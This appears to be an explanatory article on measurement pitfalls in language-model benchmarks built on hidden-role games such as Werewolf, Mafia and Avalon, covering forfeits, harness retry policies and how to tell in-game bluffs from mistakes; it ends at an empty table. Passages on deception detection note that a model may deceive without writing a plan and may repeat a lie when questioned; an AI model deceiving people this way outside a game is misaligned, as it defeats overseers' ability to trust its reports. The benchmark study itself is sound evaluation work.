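# Measurement pitfalls in social-deduction benchmarks for language models

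## How a hidden-role game becomes a score for a model

In hidden-role games, also called social-deduction games, players belong to secret teams. A small team, the minority side, knows its own members and wins by staying hidden. The majority side starts out not knowing who is who and wins by finding the minority. Players accuse, defend themselves and vote, so much depends on lying well and noticing lies. Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Among Us are well-known examples.

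Researchers now have large language models play these games and use the results as a benchmark, a standard test meant to give different models comparable scores. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, class Werewolf among the games where talk is itself a strategy. Part of the appeal is that the rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the talk. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, prefer this to using another language model as a judge, which they consider costly and noisy. Another motive is safety. When Google DeepMind added Werewolf to a public leaderboard in February 2026, Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that a model has to play both the villager who detects manipulation and the werewolf who practises it, with nothing at stake outside the game.

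### One game of Werewolf

A common version of Werewolf has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers without special powers. The seer and the doctor belong to the village, so the sides are two against six. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025), *WOLF* (2025) and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) all used this line-up, though their other rules were not always the same.

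The game starts at night. The werewolves, who know each other, choose a player to kill. The doctor chooses a player to protect, and nobody dies if the werewolves chose the same one. The seer picks one player and privately learns that player's role. In the morning, a software moderator announces any death.

The survivors then debate. In Werewolf Arena, the debate lasts at most eight turns, and players bid for each turn from 0 (happy to listen) to 4 (must answer someone who has addressed them). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead have players speak in rotation for up to two rounds. After the debate, the players vote to exile one player. Werewolf Arena requires a majority, while Game Arena exiles whoever gets the most votes, or nobody if there is a tie. Night follows, and the cycle repeats. The village wins once it has exiled both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half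 of the remaining players.

If the doctor never guesses right and every vote exiles someone, the village gets at most three votes and has to exile a werewolf in two of them. For example, two werewolves face five other players after the first night. A wrong exile leaves four others, and the next night's kill leaves three. A second wrong exile makes it two against two, which is a werewolf win. If each exile were a random draw from the survivors, the village would win 24 games in 105, about 23%.

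Communication can change the village's win rate a great deal. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games without any exchange of information, and the village won 1.2% of them, mainly because random votes seldom produce the majority required to exile a player. They then added a seer who announces every werewolf they find and is always believed, and report that the village won every game. The 100% cannot be exact, because under their published pseudocode the werewolves kill the seer before the first investigation in about 15% of games, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

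Mafia is the same game with gangsters in place of werewolves and, usually, a detective in place of the seer. In The Resistance, nobody dies. Players choose teams for up to five missions, and a hidden opponent on a team can secretly make its mission fail. Three successes or three failures decide the game. Avalon adds Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil, and an Assassin, who can still win for the evil side at the end by identifying Merlin. Among Us is a video game in which crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while impostors kill them. Players debate and vote only when someone reports a body or calls a meeting. The crew can also win by finishing its tasks.

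### From a finished game to a number

A language model takes in and returns text, and a harness connects it to the game. The harness is software that supplies the rules and the game state, reads the model's answer and handles errors. In Game Arena, the harness gives each player a chronological log of everything that player is entitled to know, a description of the current task, and an instruction to put the team's victory above the player's own survival. The model writes some private reasoning and then an action. If the harness cannot read the action, it asks again, and after a set number of failures the player forfeits the turn. The game engine applies each legal move, shows the result to the players allowed to see it, and continues until one side has won. Scoring uses only whether the village or the werewolves won.

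The simplest score is a win rate. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), which uses a Werewolf variant with a witch instead of a doctor, defines it as the share of games in which a model was on the winning team, and adds a separate rate for each side. Win rates calculated separately for each role or side are called role-conditioned win rates. If a model plays 40 eight-player games with randomly dealt roles, on average it will be a werewolf in ten of them. Suppose it wins six of those ten and 12 of the 30 it plays for the village. Its overall win rate is 45%, but its win rate is 60% as a werewolf and 40% for the village.

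Many benchmarks also use the results to compute a rating, a number fitted so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. He et al. do this by pairing agents across the two teams and comparing their scores. Agents on the same team all get the same score, because only the team is scored.

What any of these numbers describes depends on who else was playing. There are three usual arrangements:

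- In a game between single-model teams, one model fills every seat on a side and another model fills every seat opposite. He and colleagues use this arrangement for their hidden-role games, with six games for each pair of models.
- At a mixed table, different models fill the seats, so a model's teammates differ from it too. The Game Arena leaderboard rests on 31,472 games among eight models, with models sharing teams in many combinations.
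- In self-play, one model fills every seat on both sides. It wins and loses every game at once, so self-play cannot rank models, but it can show whether a set of rules favours one side when that model plays.

When one model plays a whole team, a win reflects how well several copies of it work together. At a mixed table, a villager's win is partly due to five other players, so comparing models requires measuring how much those players affect the result.

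### Two early designs

In *AVALONBENCH*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) wrote rule-based bots for the roles in Avalon, then replaced one bot at a time with a language model. The bots are crude: they ignore what the other players say and how they vote, and reason only from how many players failed each mission. The paper's abstract reports that ChatGPT, playing on the good side against evil bots, won 22.2% of games, compared with 38.2% for a good bot. The model, GPT-3.5, held only one seat, that of a Servant (an ordinary good player), and bots played all the others, although a reader could easily take the abstract to mean that ChatGPT ran the whole good side. In a parallel test, it played the Assassin.

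| Seat under test | Rule-based bot | GPT-3.5, no discussion | GPT-3.5, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant (good) | 38.2% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Assassin (evil) | 61.8% | 26.7% | 66.7% |

This design fixes the rules, the role, and the way every other player decides, but not the discussion. The bots cannot speak, so in games with discussion a language model wrote their lines, and Light and colleagues used the same model that was under test. Switching from GPT-3.5 to Llama 2, the other model they tried, therefore changes every player's lines.

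With discussion, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the bot as the Assassin, but it never won by making missions fail. All of its wins came from identifying Merlin at the end. Light and colleagues suspect that the models reveal identities when they talk. If so, the Assassin's apparent skill at deduction comes partly from Merlin, also played by GPT-3.5, giving away its identity.

The Servant comparison is limited by sample size, because Light and colleagues ran only 30 games for GPT-3.5, against 1,000 for the all-bot baseline. GPT-3.5's reported win rate of 22.2% is not possible in 30 games (six wins make 20%, seven make 23.3%), so the true count must have been different. If we assume 30 games anyway, the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true win rates compatible with the result at that level, runs from about 11% to 40%. The bot's 38.2% lies just inside it. GPT-3.5 was probably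 the weaker Servant, but the evidence is thinner than the two percentages suggest. It was also not obviously worse at identifying which side each player was on, with 76.0% accuracy with discussion, compared with the bot's 71.8%. The win rate alone does not show why it lost games.

In the same paper's self-play test, evil won 83.3% of 60 games with GPT-3.5 in every seat, compared with 61.8% under the same rules with bots in every seat.

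A year later, Bailis and colleagues dropped the bots and had language models play each other in single-model teams. They tested three Gemini models from Google and three GPT models from OpenAI. Within each family, every pair played ten games, five with each model as the werewolves. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the other Gemini models both as the werewolves and as the village, and GPT-4 came out slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 then played ten games against each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro was stronger overall, especially as the village.

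Here both models in a pair had the same rules, harness and number of games on each side, and the opponents could respond to what other players said, unlike the Avalon bots. The rules were also meant to give both sides even chances, but the evidence for this is five self-play games per model. With five games, the reported "balanced" band of 40–60% means two or three wins, and a side with a true win rate of 70% would fall within it in 44% of such tests.

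Four of the six models in the tournament never met a model from the other family, so the results don't rank, say, Gemini Flash against GPT-3.5. Bailis and colleagues also warn that ten games per pair may not be statistically robust. Another problem is that when one model plays all the werewolves and another plays the whole village, differences in writing style are a clue to who is on which team, and both models seemed good at picking this up. GPT-4's werewolves were wordy and spoke 3.13 times per round on average, against 1.75 for Gemini's, which gave the Gemini villagers more chances to spot them. Some of Gemini's success as the village may therefore come from skill at recognising GPT-4 rather than at catching liars, and that skill might not help in a game where all the players write alike.

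### What a single result mixes together

Both designs, and the much larger ones since, start from a single win or loss shared by a whole team, which can conceal a lot about how the team played. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) shows a game of Werewolf in which a trained model plays the village. Its seer makes a speech accusing two players, the other three villagers repeat it word for word, and all four vote out a werewolf and win. In Chameleon, a related game in which one player has to hide that they do not know a secret word, the same model plays that role. It repeats another player's clue and accusation, the players vote out someone innocent, and the model wins again. Both games are recorded as wins, though the model won them mostly by copying.

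Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues state that raw win rates in Werewolf mix a model's skill with the luck of the role it drew, and they list how to credit individual models fairly in team games as an open question. The rules may also favour one side, a teammate may win or lose the game for the model, an opponent may lose turns to badly formatted answers, and chance alone can put the weaker model ahead over a few dozen games. Before reading a win rate as a measure of deception or detection, one has to check for broken rules, false beliefs about the game and unequal roles, as well as how teammates and opponents were chosen, how many games were played, and how the results were turned into a rating.

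## Telling broken rules and forfeits from weak play

A model can lose a game of Mafia because it trusted the wrong player, or because it wrote "I vote for player 3" when the harness could only read a number in square brackets. The win rate counts both as losses. An invalid action is a move the game engine cannot accept because it is malformed, like that vote, or against the rules, like a doctor's attempt to protect a dead player. A forfeit is a turn or game that a player loses through invalid actions rather than through play. Comparing two models' win rates requires knowing how often each model forfeited, how often the other players in its games did, and how the harness handled those forfeits.

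### What a harness can do with an invalid action

One option is to prevent illegal moves. The *Tutorial* for PettingZoo, a software library for multi-agent games, recommends action masking, which lets the program choose only from legal moves. A language model writes free text, so the nearest equivalent is to list the legal moves in the prompt. *ChessArena* (2025) reports losses by checkmate and by forfeit separately, with and without such a list. Without it, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking lost eight games by checkmate and nine by forfeit. With it, the model lost seven games, all by checkmate. If it played a similar number of games both ways, nearly all of the improvement came from avoiding forfeits, and its chess was about as good as before.

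Most harnesses let the model retry after an illegal move, but they differ in how much feedback they give. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024), the model sees its rejected move, the reason for the rejection and how many more errors will disqualify it. In Game Arena's chess, the model is told only that the move was illegal. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues deliberately withhold the reason so that the model has to find its own mistake. The same model could well forfeit more often under the second policy.

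When the retries run out, the harness has several options:

- It can substitute a default move. Game Arena's poker harness checks, or folds if there is a bet to answer, after a second illegal action in a row.
- It can take away the turn, as in Game Arena's Werewolf.
- It can declare the game lost. Four failed attempts at a move have this effect in Game Arena's chess, and PettingZoo supplies ready-made code that ends a game as a loss for whoever made the illegal move.
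- It can void the game. Clocktower Radio (2026), a benchmark built on the hidden-role game Blood on the Clocktower, does this when errors persist after retries.

Suppose a model runs out of retries in one game in ten and wins half of the others. If the harness counts the games with exhausted retries as losses, the win rate falls to 45%. If it voids them, the win rate stays near 50%. If it only skips a turn, and the model still wins 40% of those games, the win rate is 49%. Opponents' forfeits raise the model's win rate. In a two-sided contest where any forfeit loses the game, if a model forfeits a share *f* of its games, its opponents forfeit a share *g*, and it wins a share *w* of the rest, its win rate is *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*w*.

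Game Arena's three policies also penalize the same mistake very differently. A model that runs out of retries loses one of its 40 games against an opponent in chess, but only one hand out of 20,000 in poker and a single turn in Werewolf.

Policies can also change while results are coming in. Clocktower Radio's *Changes* (2026) lists a new retry procedure under March 24, 2026. A later version of the page lists the voiding of games under March 25 and, under March 26, a rule that silently turns a repeated nomination into a decision to wait. Win rates from before and after these changes are not quite comparable.

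### The MindGames audit

The most detailed record of how invalid actions affect a hidden-role leaderboard comes from MindGames, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) analyses 944 agents that 76 teams entered in four games. One was Secret Mafia, which has two mafia, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. A player who casts an invalid vote gets one retry, and a second invalid vote in a row removes that player from the game. The harness silently corrects invalid choices by the doctor or the detective. It discards games in which an agent ran out of time, so those failures are missing from the record.

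In the final stage, 444 of 882 games of Secret Mafia (50.3%) had at least one error, compared with 77.9% of games in the open stage before it. For the final stage, Wang and colleagues list 399 invalid moves and 45 attempts to protect a dead player. These add up to exactly 444, so the list probably includes only one error per game, and there may have been more.

The audit then attributes errors to agents in the small-model division, which allowed only open-weight models under nine billion parameters. "Caused" counts games in which the agent made at least one error, and "witnessed" counts games in which another player did. A game can appear in both columns. The forfeit columns count only errors that ended a game.

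| Agent | Games | Clean | Caused | Witnessed | Own forfeits | Others' forfeits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 1 | 4 | 129 | 4 | 61 | 73.1% |
| Tungsten | 132 | 1 | 10 | 131 | 5 | 63 | 64.4% |
| Odyssean | 106 | 1 | 0 | 105 | 0 | 46 | 46.2% |
| Revac | 122 | 1 | 11 | 121 | 11 | 58 | 48.4% |
| Phoenix | 132 | 1 | 111 | 92 | 43 | 53 | 13.6% |

The top-ranked agent, from RLGaming, made errors in only four of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them and forfeited in 61. Games cut short this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the expected 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or deduction. Wang and colleagues call this problem an error-survival confound, meaning that an agent may rank highly because it was still in the game when others dropped out.

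#### Why half of all games were clean but only one per top agent

A clean game is one in which no player made an invalid action. If half of all games were clean, RLGaming's agent should have had about 65 clean games, but it had one. According to the appendices, this is because the 882 games cover both divisions, while the agents in the table all played in a separate pool of seven small agents. Those seven filled 798 seats, enough for about 133 six-player games, so almost every game in the pool included Phoenix, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

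Other players also made errors in 92 of Phoenix's games, and the four agents ranked above it can account for at most 25 of those. The two lowest-ranked agents in the pool, which are not in the table, must have made errors in the rest. The one error-free game in each row is probably the same game. If so, about 99% of games in the small pool had an error, compared with about 42% of the other 750 or so, so the headline figure of 50.3% doesn't reflect the error rate in either group.

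#### Did the forfeits help the top agents?

RLGaming's agent forfeited 3% of its games, and other players forfeited in 47%. With those figures, the formula above gives an agent of average skill (*w* = 50%) a win rate of 72%, close to the 73.1% that RLGaming's agent achieved. Forfeits could therefore explain its first place, but this match does not prove that they do.

But the formula assumes that every forfeit by another player is a win. This can't be right, because the table lists 53 such forfeits for Phoenix and only 18 wins in total. The published table calls these "opponent" errors, but the released data use "opponent" for every other player, including teammates. In six-player Mafia, any two players have an 8 in 15 chance of being on opposite sides, so another player's forfeit is almost as likely to come from a teammate as from the other side.

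Error avoidance alone does not explain the ranking either. Odyssean's agent never made an error and won 46.2% of its games, slightly less than Revac, which forfeited 11. Even if all of Phoenix's 18 wins came from the 89 games it did not forfeit, it won only 20% of those. Forfeits affected about half of the games in this pool, enough to make the ranking unreliable. It is still unclear whether they favoured the top agents, though the released game records could show this.

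Forfeits favour the mafia. After the first night, unless the doctor saved the victim, two mafia face three other players. Removing one of those three for invalid voting leaves two against two, and the mafia win immediately, whereas removing a mafia member leaves one against three and the game continues. This may be why the audit's tables refer to games ended by an error, although under its rules the player leaves and the game continues.

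### Two warning signs and their thresholds

Wang and colleagues propose two checks for other benchmarks. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the median game that ends in failure stops before half its expected length, they advise reading the leaderboard as a measure of robustness to other players' failures.

Both checks make sense, but the thresholds are fitted to four games. The final-stage error rates were 0% in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, 8.5% in Colonel Blotto (a game of dividing troops between battlefields), 38.6% in the word game Codenames and 50.3% in Secret Mafia. Any cut-off between 9% and 38% would sort these games the same way. Wang and colleagues give no separate argument for 30% or for one half, and they do not test the rule on a fifth game. The Prisoner's Dilemma rate is 0% partly because the harness replaces any invalid choice with "cooperate".

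The length check calls for a median, but the audit reports averages. The expected 8 to 12 turns are also well above the average of 5.4 turns in the final stage of Secret Mafia. That average understates normal length because it includes games cut short, but half of it is 2.7, and "fewer than three" might not be below that.

Games with more players are also more likely to contain an error. If errors are independent, 30% of games will contain one when each player errs in 16% of games at a table of two, 6% at a table of six, or 4% at a table of eight. Eight-player Werewolf would therefore trigger the warning with much more reliable players than chess would. Crossing a threshold is a good reason to read the game logs, but falling just under one does not show that a benchmark is sound. Error rates per player, and the share of games that ended in a forfeit, are easier to compare across games.

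### When the server fails

An action can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the model's play. A benchmark that sends many requests at once may overload the provider's server, so that some answers never arrive. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, point out that such failures can look like a difference in strategy because they do not harm both sides equally.

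Their version of Werewolf has three werewolves, a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers. The witch learns whom the werewolves attacked and may save that player or poison someone. When an action fails, the harness substitutes a safe legal one. For the witch, that can mean doing nothing, so the village loses a possible save or poisoning. If one werewolf's nomination fails, though, the other two can still choose a victim.

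Failed requests can affect the witch far more often than the werewolves. Suppose 5% of requests fail, independently of each other, and one valid nomination is enough for a kill. The witch then loses her action on one night in 20, while three werewolves lose their kill on one night in 8,000. The advantage shrinks as werewolves leave the game, and a lone werewolf loses its kill as often as the witch loses her action. On an overloaded server, a model would look like a better werewolf and a worse villager than it is. If only one provider's server is overloaded, the failures count against that provider's models.

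Gao and colleagues tested for this and did not find it. They ran 200 games at a concurrency (how much runs in parallel) of 4 and 100 games at a concurrency of 32, and recorded no model errors in either set. The village won 39% of games at the lower concurrency and 30% at the higher. The 95% confidence interval for that nine-point difference runs from about −2 to 20 points, so chance could explain it. The mechanism they describe cannot, because it depends on failures and they recorded none. Their argument about unequal harm is convincing, but they have not observed the effect.

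Counting replaced decisions by game and by role is more informative than counting them as a share of all decisions. In their logs of the 200 games at the lower load, the harness replaced 28 of 11,724 decisions because they broke the rules or were unreadable. That is only 0.24% of decisions, but it could have affected up to 28 games, or 14% of the games.

Game Arena's Werewolf harness counts only unreadable answers towards a forfeit. If the connection to a model fails, the harness retries after increasingly long pauses. The effect of a forfeited turn still depends on the role. A doctor who forfeits protects nobody that night, while a werewolf who forfeits may still have a partner to choose the victim. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report retries in chess in some detail but don't count forfeited turns in Werewolf, so we can't tell how much forfeits contributed to, for example, GPT-5 mini's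 last place.

### Recounting on clean games

An obvious remedy is to count only clean games. Suppose two equally skilled models, A and B, each play 200 games with the same teammates and opponents, none of whom make errors. Each model wins half of the games it completes. A never forfeits, while B forfeits 40 games at random and loses them all. A wins 100 games (50%) and B wins 80 (40%), a gap just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Counting only clean games, B wins 80 of 160, or 50%, the same as A.

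The recount works here because B's forfeits are random. In practice, errors are often concentrated in particular kinds of game. In Game Arena's chess, the models that needed many retries typically used only 10–20% of them in the first half of a game, because they made more illegal moves as positions became more complicated. Suppose half of the 200 games are short and half are long. Both models would win 70% of the short games and 30% of the long ones, and all 40 of B's forfeits come in long games.

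| | A | B, random forfeits | B, forfeits only in long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 88 of 200 (44%) |
| Clean games | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 88 of 160 (55%) |

In the last column, B falsely appears to trail by six points before the recount and to lead by five after it. Removing B's forfeits also removes 40 of its hardest games. If the models usually won long games and lost short ones, the recount would make B look worse than it is.

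Roles can cause the same bias. A doctor or detective has to name a valid target at night, which gives it more chances to make an error than an ordinary villager has. A model's clean games will then include too few games in those roles and too many in the others. Evaluators can correct this by calculating the clean win rate for each role and weighting the rates by how often the model was dealt that role across all its games. The same correction does not work for game length, because a forfeit shortens the game.

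A more cautious approach is to calculate the lowest and highest win rates B could have had without forfeits. In the last column, B would have won 44% of its games if it had lost all 40 forfeited games anyway, and 64% if it had won them all. The true figure, 50%, lies between them. The range is wide because B forfeited a fifth of its games. With four forfeits, it would be only two points wide.

Excluding forfeits would leave each of the five small agents in Secret Mafia with only one game, too few to judge its play. A partial recount is possible in Codenames, where an illegal clue loses the game at once. The team In2AI won 39 of 69 games (57%) and forfeited four, while the team STARS won 28 of 69 (41%) and forfeited 17. Excluding each team's own forfeits raises In2AI's win rate to 60% (39 of 65) and that of STARS to 54% (28 of 52), so the gap shrinks from 16 points to six. Both recounted figures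 still include games that other players forfeited.

### Is following the rules part of the skill?

Whether to remove forfeits depends on what the benchmark should measure. One view is that a player who cannot make a legal move is a bad player, and that an agent that often gives unusable answers would be of little use outside the game too. The chess results support this view. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest players, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest, consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. A model that leaves its king in check, a typical mistake, has probably lost track of the position, which would also make its legal moves worse.

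Wang and colleagues similarly argue that invalid moves and attempts to protect dead players in Secret Mafia both come from an outdated picture of the game. This is plausible for the 45 attempts to protect a dead player. But according to their appendix, only 20.3% of the failures in the final stage were readable moves that broke a rule. The other 79.7% were answers that the game engine could not parse, and a formatting error such as a missing bracket is little evidence of whether a model knows who is still alive.

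The opposing view is that invalid actions mostly reflect the interface. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark of xiangqi (Chinese chess), found that losses through invalid or missing moves did not rise or fall with playing strength. Qwen 3.7 Max won more often than most models when it could see the board, yet it lost 25.5% of those trials through such errors. With a restricted view of the board, its rate fell to 3.4%, while Mistral Large 3's rose from 1.1% to 93.8%. An error rate that changes this much with what the model sees is hardly a stable property of the model.

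A benchmark that claims to measure deception or detection should, by default, repair formatting errors where it can and report their number separately. Readable moves that break a rule are harder to dismiss. A doctor who protects a dead player has misunderstood the state of the game, and keeping track of that state is part of working out who is lying. Removing such errors would overstate the model's skill, so it is fairest to publish the win rate both with and without them. The error count will still miss a player who accuses a dead villager during the debate, because a false statement about the game breaks no rule.

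## Checking whether players describe the game as it is

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, give an example from Avalon of a false statement that breaks no rule. A player called Kira argues against Jane because the last mission failed with Jane on the team, but the team was Paul and Sam. If Kira believes this, it is a hallucinated game state, meaning a false statement or belief about what has happened in the game, made by mistake rather than as a bluff. If Kira is an evil player who wants Jane off the next team, the same sentence may be a lie. A benchmark that counts every false statement as deception will count a model's mistakes about the game as skill at deception.

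*Verbal Werewolf* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes other errors without counting them. Less capable models often overlooked their special abilities. One version of DeepSeek-V3 judged players named after celebrities by the celebrities' real-world reputations, suspecting the player called Jack Ma because the real Jack Ma is a businessman. Some false statements came from a previous game. When Fan and colleagues interrupted a game and started another, the provider's server sometimes returned text from the old one, which they attribute to undocumented caching.

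### What separates a lie from a mistake

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Being wrong or hallucinating does not count, so calling a statement deceptive requires evidence of what the speaker believed. In a hidden-role game, that evidence is what the harness had shown the player, what the player privately reasoned, and what it then said. A false statement is a mistake if it agrees with the player's private reasoning and a bluff if it contradicts it. A mistake about an earlier vote is not evidence of a bad memory if the harness had cut that vote from the log to shorten the prompt.

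A player's private reasoning does not always show whether a false claim was a bluff or a mistake. Smith and colleagues accept that an explicit plan to deceive is generally sufficient evidence of deception for current models. The absence of a plan does not rule out deception, because written reasoning is not always faithful and a model may deceive without writing its plan down. Asking the player is also unreliable, since a model that is lying may repeat the lie in its answer. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in closely related situations. In this setting, a test could replay a werewolf's turn with the model as a villager. If the model makes the same false claim, a mistake is more likely. Smith and colleagues also doubt that lying in an assigned role shows any real intent to deceive, so "bluff" here means only a knowing falsehood within the game.

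*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule to label 2,360 utterances by people playing a short form of Werewolf. A statement is true if it follows from what the speaker privately knew at that moment, false if its opposite follows, and neutral otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the rule, and its labels matched human judgement for 96.6% of a sample. The rule rightly doesn't count a villager as lying for repeating a werewolf's lie in good faith, but it assumes that players remember everything they have seen. An earlier version of the paper describes a false statement as "an active lie", which would make Kira a liar on either side.

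### How QUACK checks statements

In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game similar to Among Us in which software can check what players say. Five Geese do tasks in a ten-room ship while one Duck tries to kill them. Players see only the room they are in. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games. In each game, one model played all five Geese, and the same model or another played the Duck.

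The check has four steps:

1. The software uses the engine's log to rebuild each player's path at every time step, including rooms the player only passed through.
2. GPT-5.5 splits each statement made in a meeting into separate claims about locations, sightings and activities, and into accusations and defences of other players.
3. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, works out which time steps a claim refers to and compares it with the log. The verdict is true, false, wrong room, near miss or unverifiable. A near miss is a claim such as "I was there the whole time" from a player who was there only briefly.
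4. The software turns the verdicts into rates for each side.

Yuan and colleagues measure four kinds of failure. *Spatial hallucination* is the share of a Goose's checkable location and sighting claims that are false or name the wrong room. One Goose, for example, reported seeing Diana alive when the Duck had already killed her. An accusation is *unsupported* if the accuser had no first-hand grounds and nobody else had named the suspect in that meeting. *Deception collapse* occurs when a Duck's lies flatly contradict the log instead of distorting the truth. *Language–action inconsistency* is a claimed task or route that does not match what the player did.

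The table gives results for each model as the Geese, over 90 games, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Games won | Spatial claims hallucinated | Accusations unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% (13.6–19.2) | 12.1% (9.2–14.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% (8.9–14.1) | 9.6% (6.6–12.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% (14.6–20.1) | 12.2% (9.6–14.9) |

GPT-5.5 won most often, but about one in six of its spatial claims was wrong. Across all three models, the rates were 15.1% for spatial hallucination and 11.5% for unsupported accusations.

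The second rate probably understates how many accusations are groundless. If one Goose accuses Bob for no reason and three others repeat it, only the first accusation counts as unsupported. The other three count as based on testimony, a category that covers 43.4% of all accusations.

A false claim counts as deception if a Duck makes it and as hallucination if a Goose does, whatever the speaker believes. Ducks made false claims 22.1% of the time, but Ducks can misremember too, and the Geese's error rate suggests that many of these claims were honest mistakes. Only 1.3% of the claims counted as deception were near misses, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign of crude lying. But confusion would also produce few near misses, and only claims about duration can be near misses at all.

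Some of the averages may also be too low. When Claude played both sides, 38.8% of the Duck's checkable claims were true and 11.2% were false, which adds up to only 50%. When Claude played the Duck against GPT-5.5, the figures were 76.4% and 23.6%, which add up to 100%. Half of the all-Claude games probably had no checkable Duck claims and were averaged in as 0% true and 0% false. Excluding them would raise the Duck's rate of false claims to 22.4%, about the same as against GPT-5.5. Wrong-room verdicts are a less likely explanation, because they would have to make up half of the claims in one line-up and none in the other. Games without checkable claims would lower the Geese's hallucination rates in the same way, so Claude's 11.5% may be too low.

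### How reliable the checkers are

A human reviewer checked 200 random claims from QUACK and agreed with both the extraction and the verdict in 199 cases. In a separate sample of 20 statements, GPT-5.5 found 220 of the 223 claims. These are good results, but the hallucination rate depends on the false claims. Most claims in the game are true, so the first sample probably contained only a few dozen false ones.

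In a less reassuring test, Yuan and colleagues took 30 games in which GPT-5.5 controlled every player and had Claude Opus 4.7 extract the claims instead. Claims per game rose from 60.4 to 71.6, and the spatial hallucination rate from 12.4% to 21.4%. The rate of unsupported accusations hardly changed (10.9% and 9.5%). If the additional claims alone explained the rise, roughly 70% of them would have to be false, so the two extractors probably interpreted some of the same sentences differently. The nine-point change in the hallucination rate is larger than the gap between any two models in the table. QUACK's hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if the same extractor produced them, and GPT-5.5's 16.4% might be much higher with a different one.

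Rahimirad and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whole messages from good players in Avalon. It flagged 20% to 33% of messages from DeepSeek-R1 agents of various sizes, and 9% to 25% from agents that tracked their suspicions with a separate probability model. The judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 examples, with four false alarms and one miss. However, the researchers had used the same examples to choose the judge's prompt, so the judge may do worse on new messages. Four false alarms per 100 messages would also account for almost half of the lowest rate, 9%.

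Error rates per message and per claim are not comparable. If each message contains three claims and 7% of claims are wrong, about 20% of messages contain an error.

### Misread rules and the WereBench alternative

Strong models also misread the game itself. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a game run by the company Foaster in which the witch saved a villager from the werewolves. A werewolf then claimed to have been the one attacked that night, and the witch believed the claim, although she knew whom she had saved. The witch's mistake could be a misunderstanding of the rules or a lapse of memory. In another of the paper's examples, the reasoning model K2-Think takes "gold water", players' slang for someone declared good, to mean someone accused of being a werewolf.

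To test whether poor knowledge of the rules caused models' errors, Song and colleagues added a one- or two-sentence reminder of the rules to their test questions. GPT-5-nano's score on questions about what to say rose by 5.7% relative to its original score. GPT-5's rose by only 0.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 0.3%. Strong models' errors on these questions probably have other causes, though the reminders may have been too short to prevent every misreading.

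Song and colleagues propose an alternative to win rates. Their dataset, WereBench, covers more than 80 televised Werewolf games between people. A model sees the public record up to a decisive moment and chooses among nine options. The correct answer is based on what the most valuable player on the winning side did next. A separate test compares the model's vote with that player's vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 72.0%, and about half of the models scored below 50%.

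This method gives every model the same situations, so teammates and opponents cannot affect the score. But it assumes that the winning player chose well. A side can win despite a bad vote, so the answer key still reflects some of the luck that affects win rates. The method also assumes that there is one best choice and that the habits of players on one television programme are the right standard. In the voting test, the human player may have relied on private knowledge, such as a seer's results, that the model never gets. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the questions and the wrong answers, which may explain part of its ten-point lead over the next-best model.

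### True statements that give a role away

A player can also harm its side by saying something true. In one WereBench question, Player 3 states flatly that Player 7 is not the witch. One answer option explains that this could expose Player 3 as a werewolf, because only the werewolves know whom they attacked, so only they can rule out that Player 7 is a witch who saved herself. K2-Think instead took Player 3's cautious manner as a sign of a good player.

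QUACK's check looks for false statements, so it cannot catch such slips. Finding them requires comparing true statements with the public record and flagging any fact the speaker could not have learned from it. The speaker's private reasoning can then help show whether the disclosure was accidental or deliberate, as it usually is when a seer announces a result.

### A worked transcript

In an invented game of eight-player Werewolf, Ana is the seer, Dan is the doctor, Ben and Cleo are the werewolves, and Eva and Finn are villagers. On the first night, the werewolves killed Hana, and Ana learned that Ben is a werewolf. The next day, four players, including Eva and Finn, voted to exile Gus. On the second night, the werewolves attacked Eva, but Dan protected her, and the moderator announced only that nobody had died. All six survivors have the full voting record in their prompts.

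| Speaker | Statement | Private reasoning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
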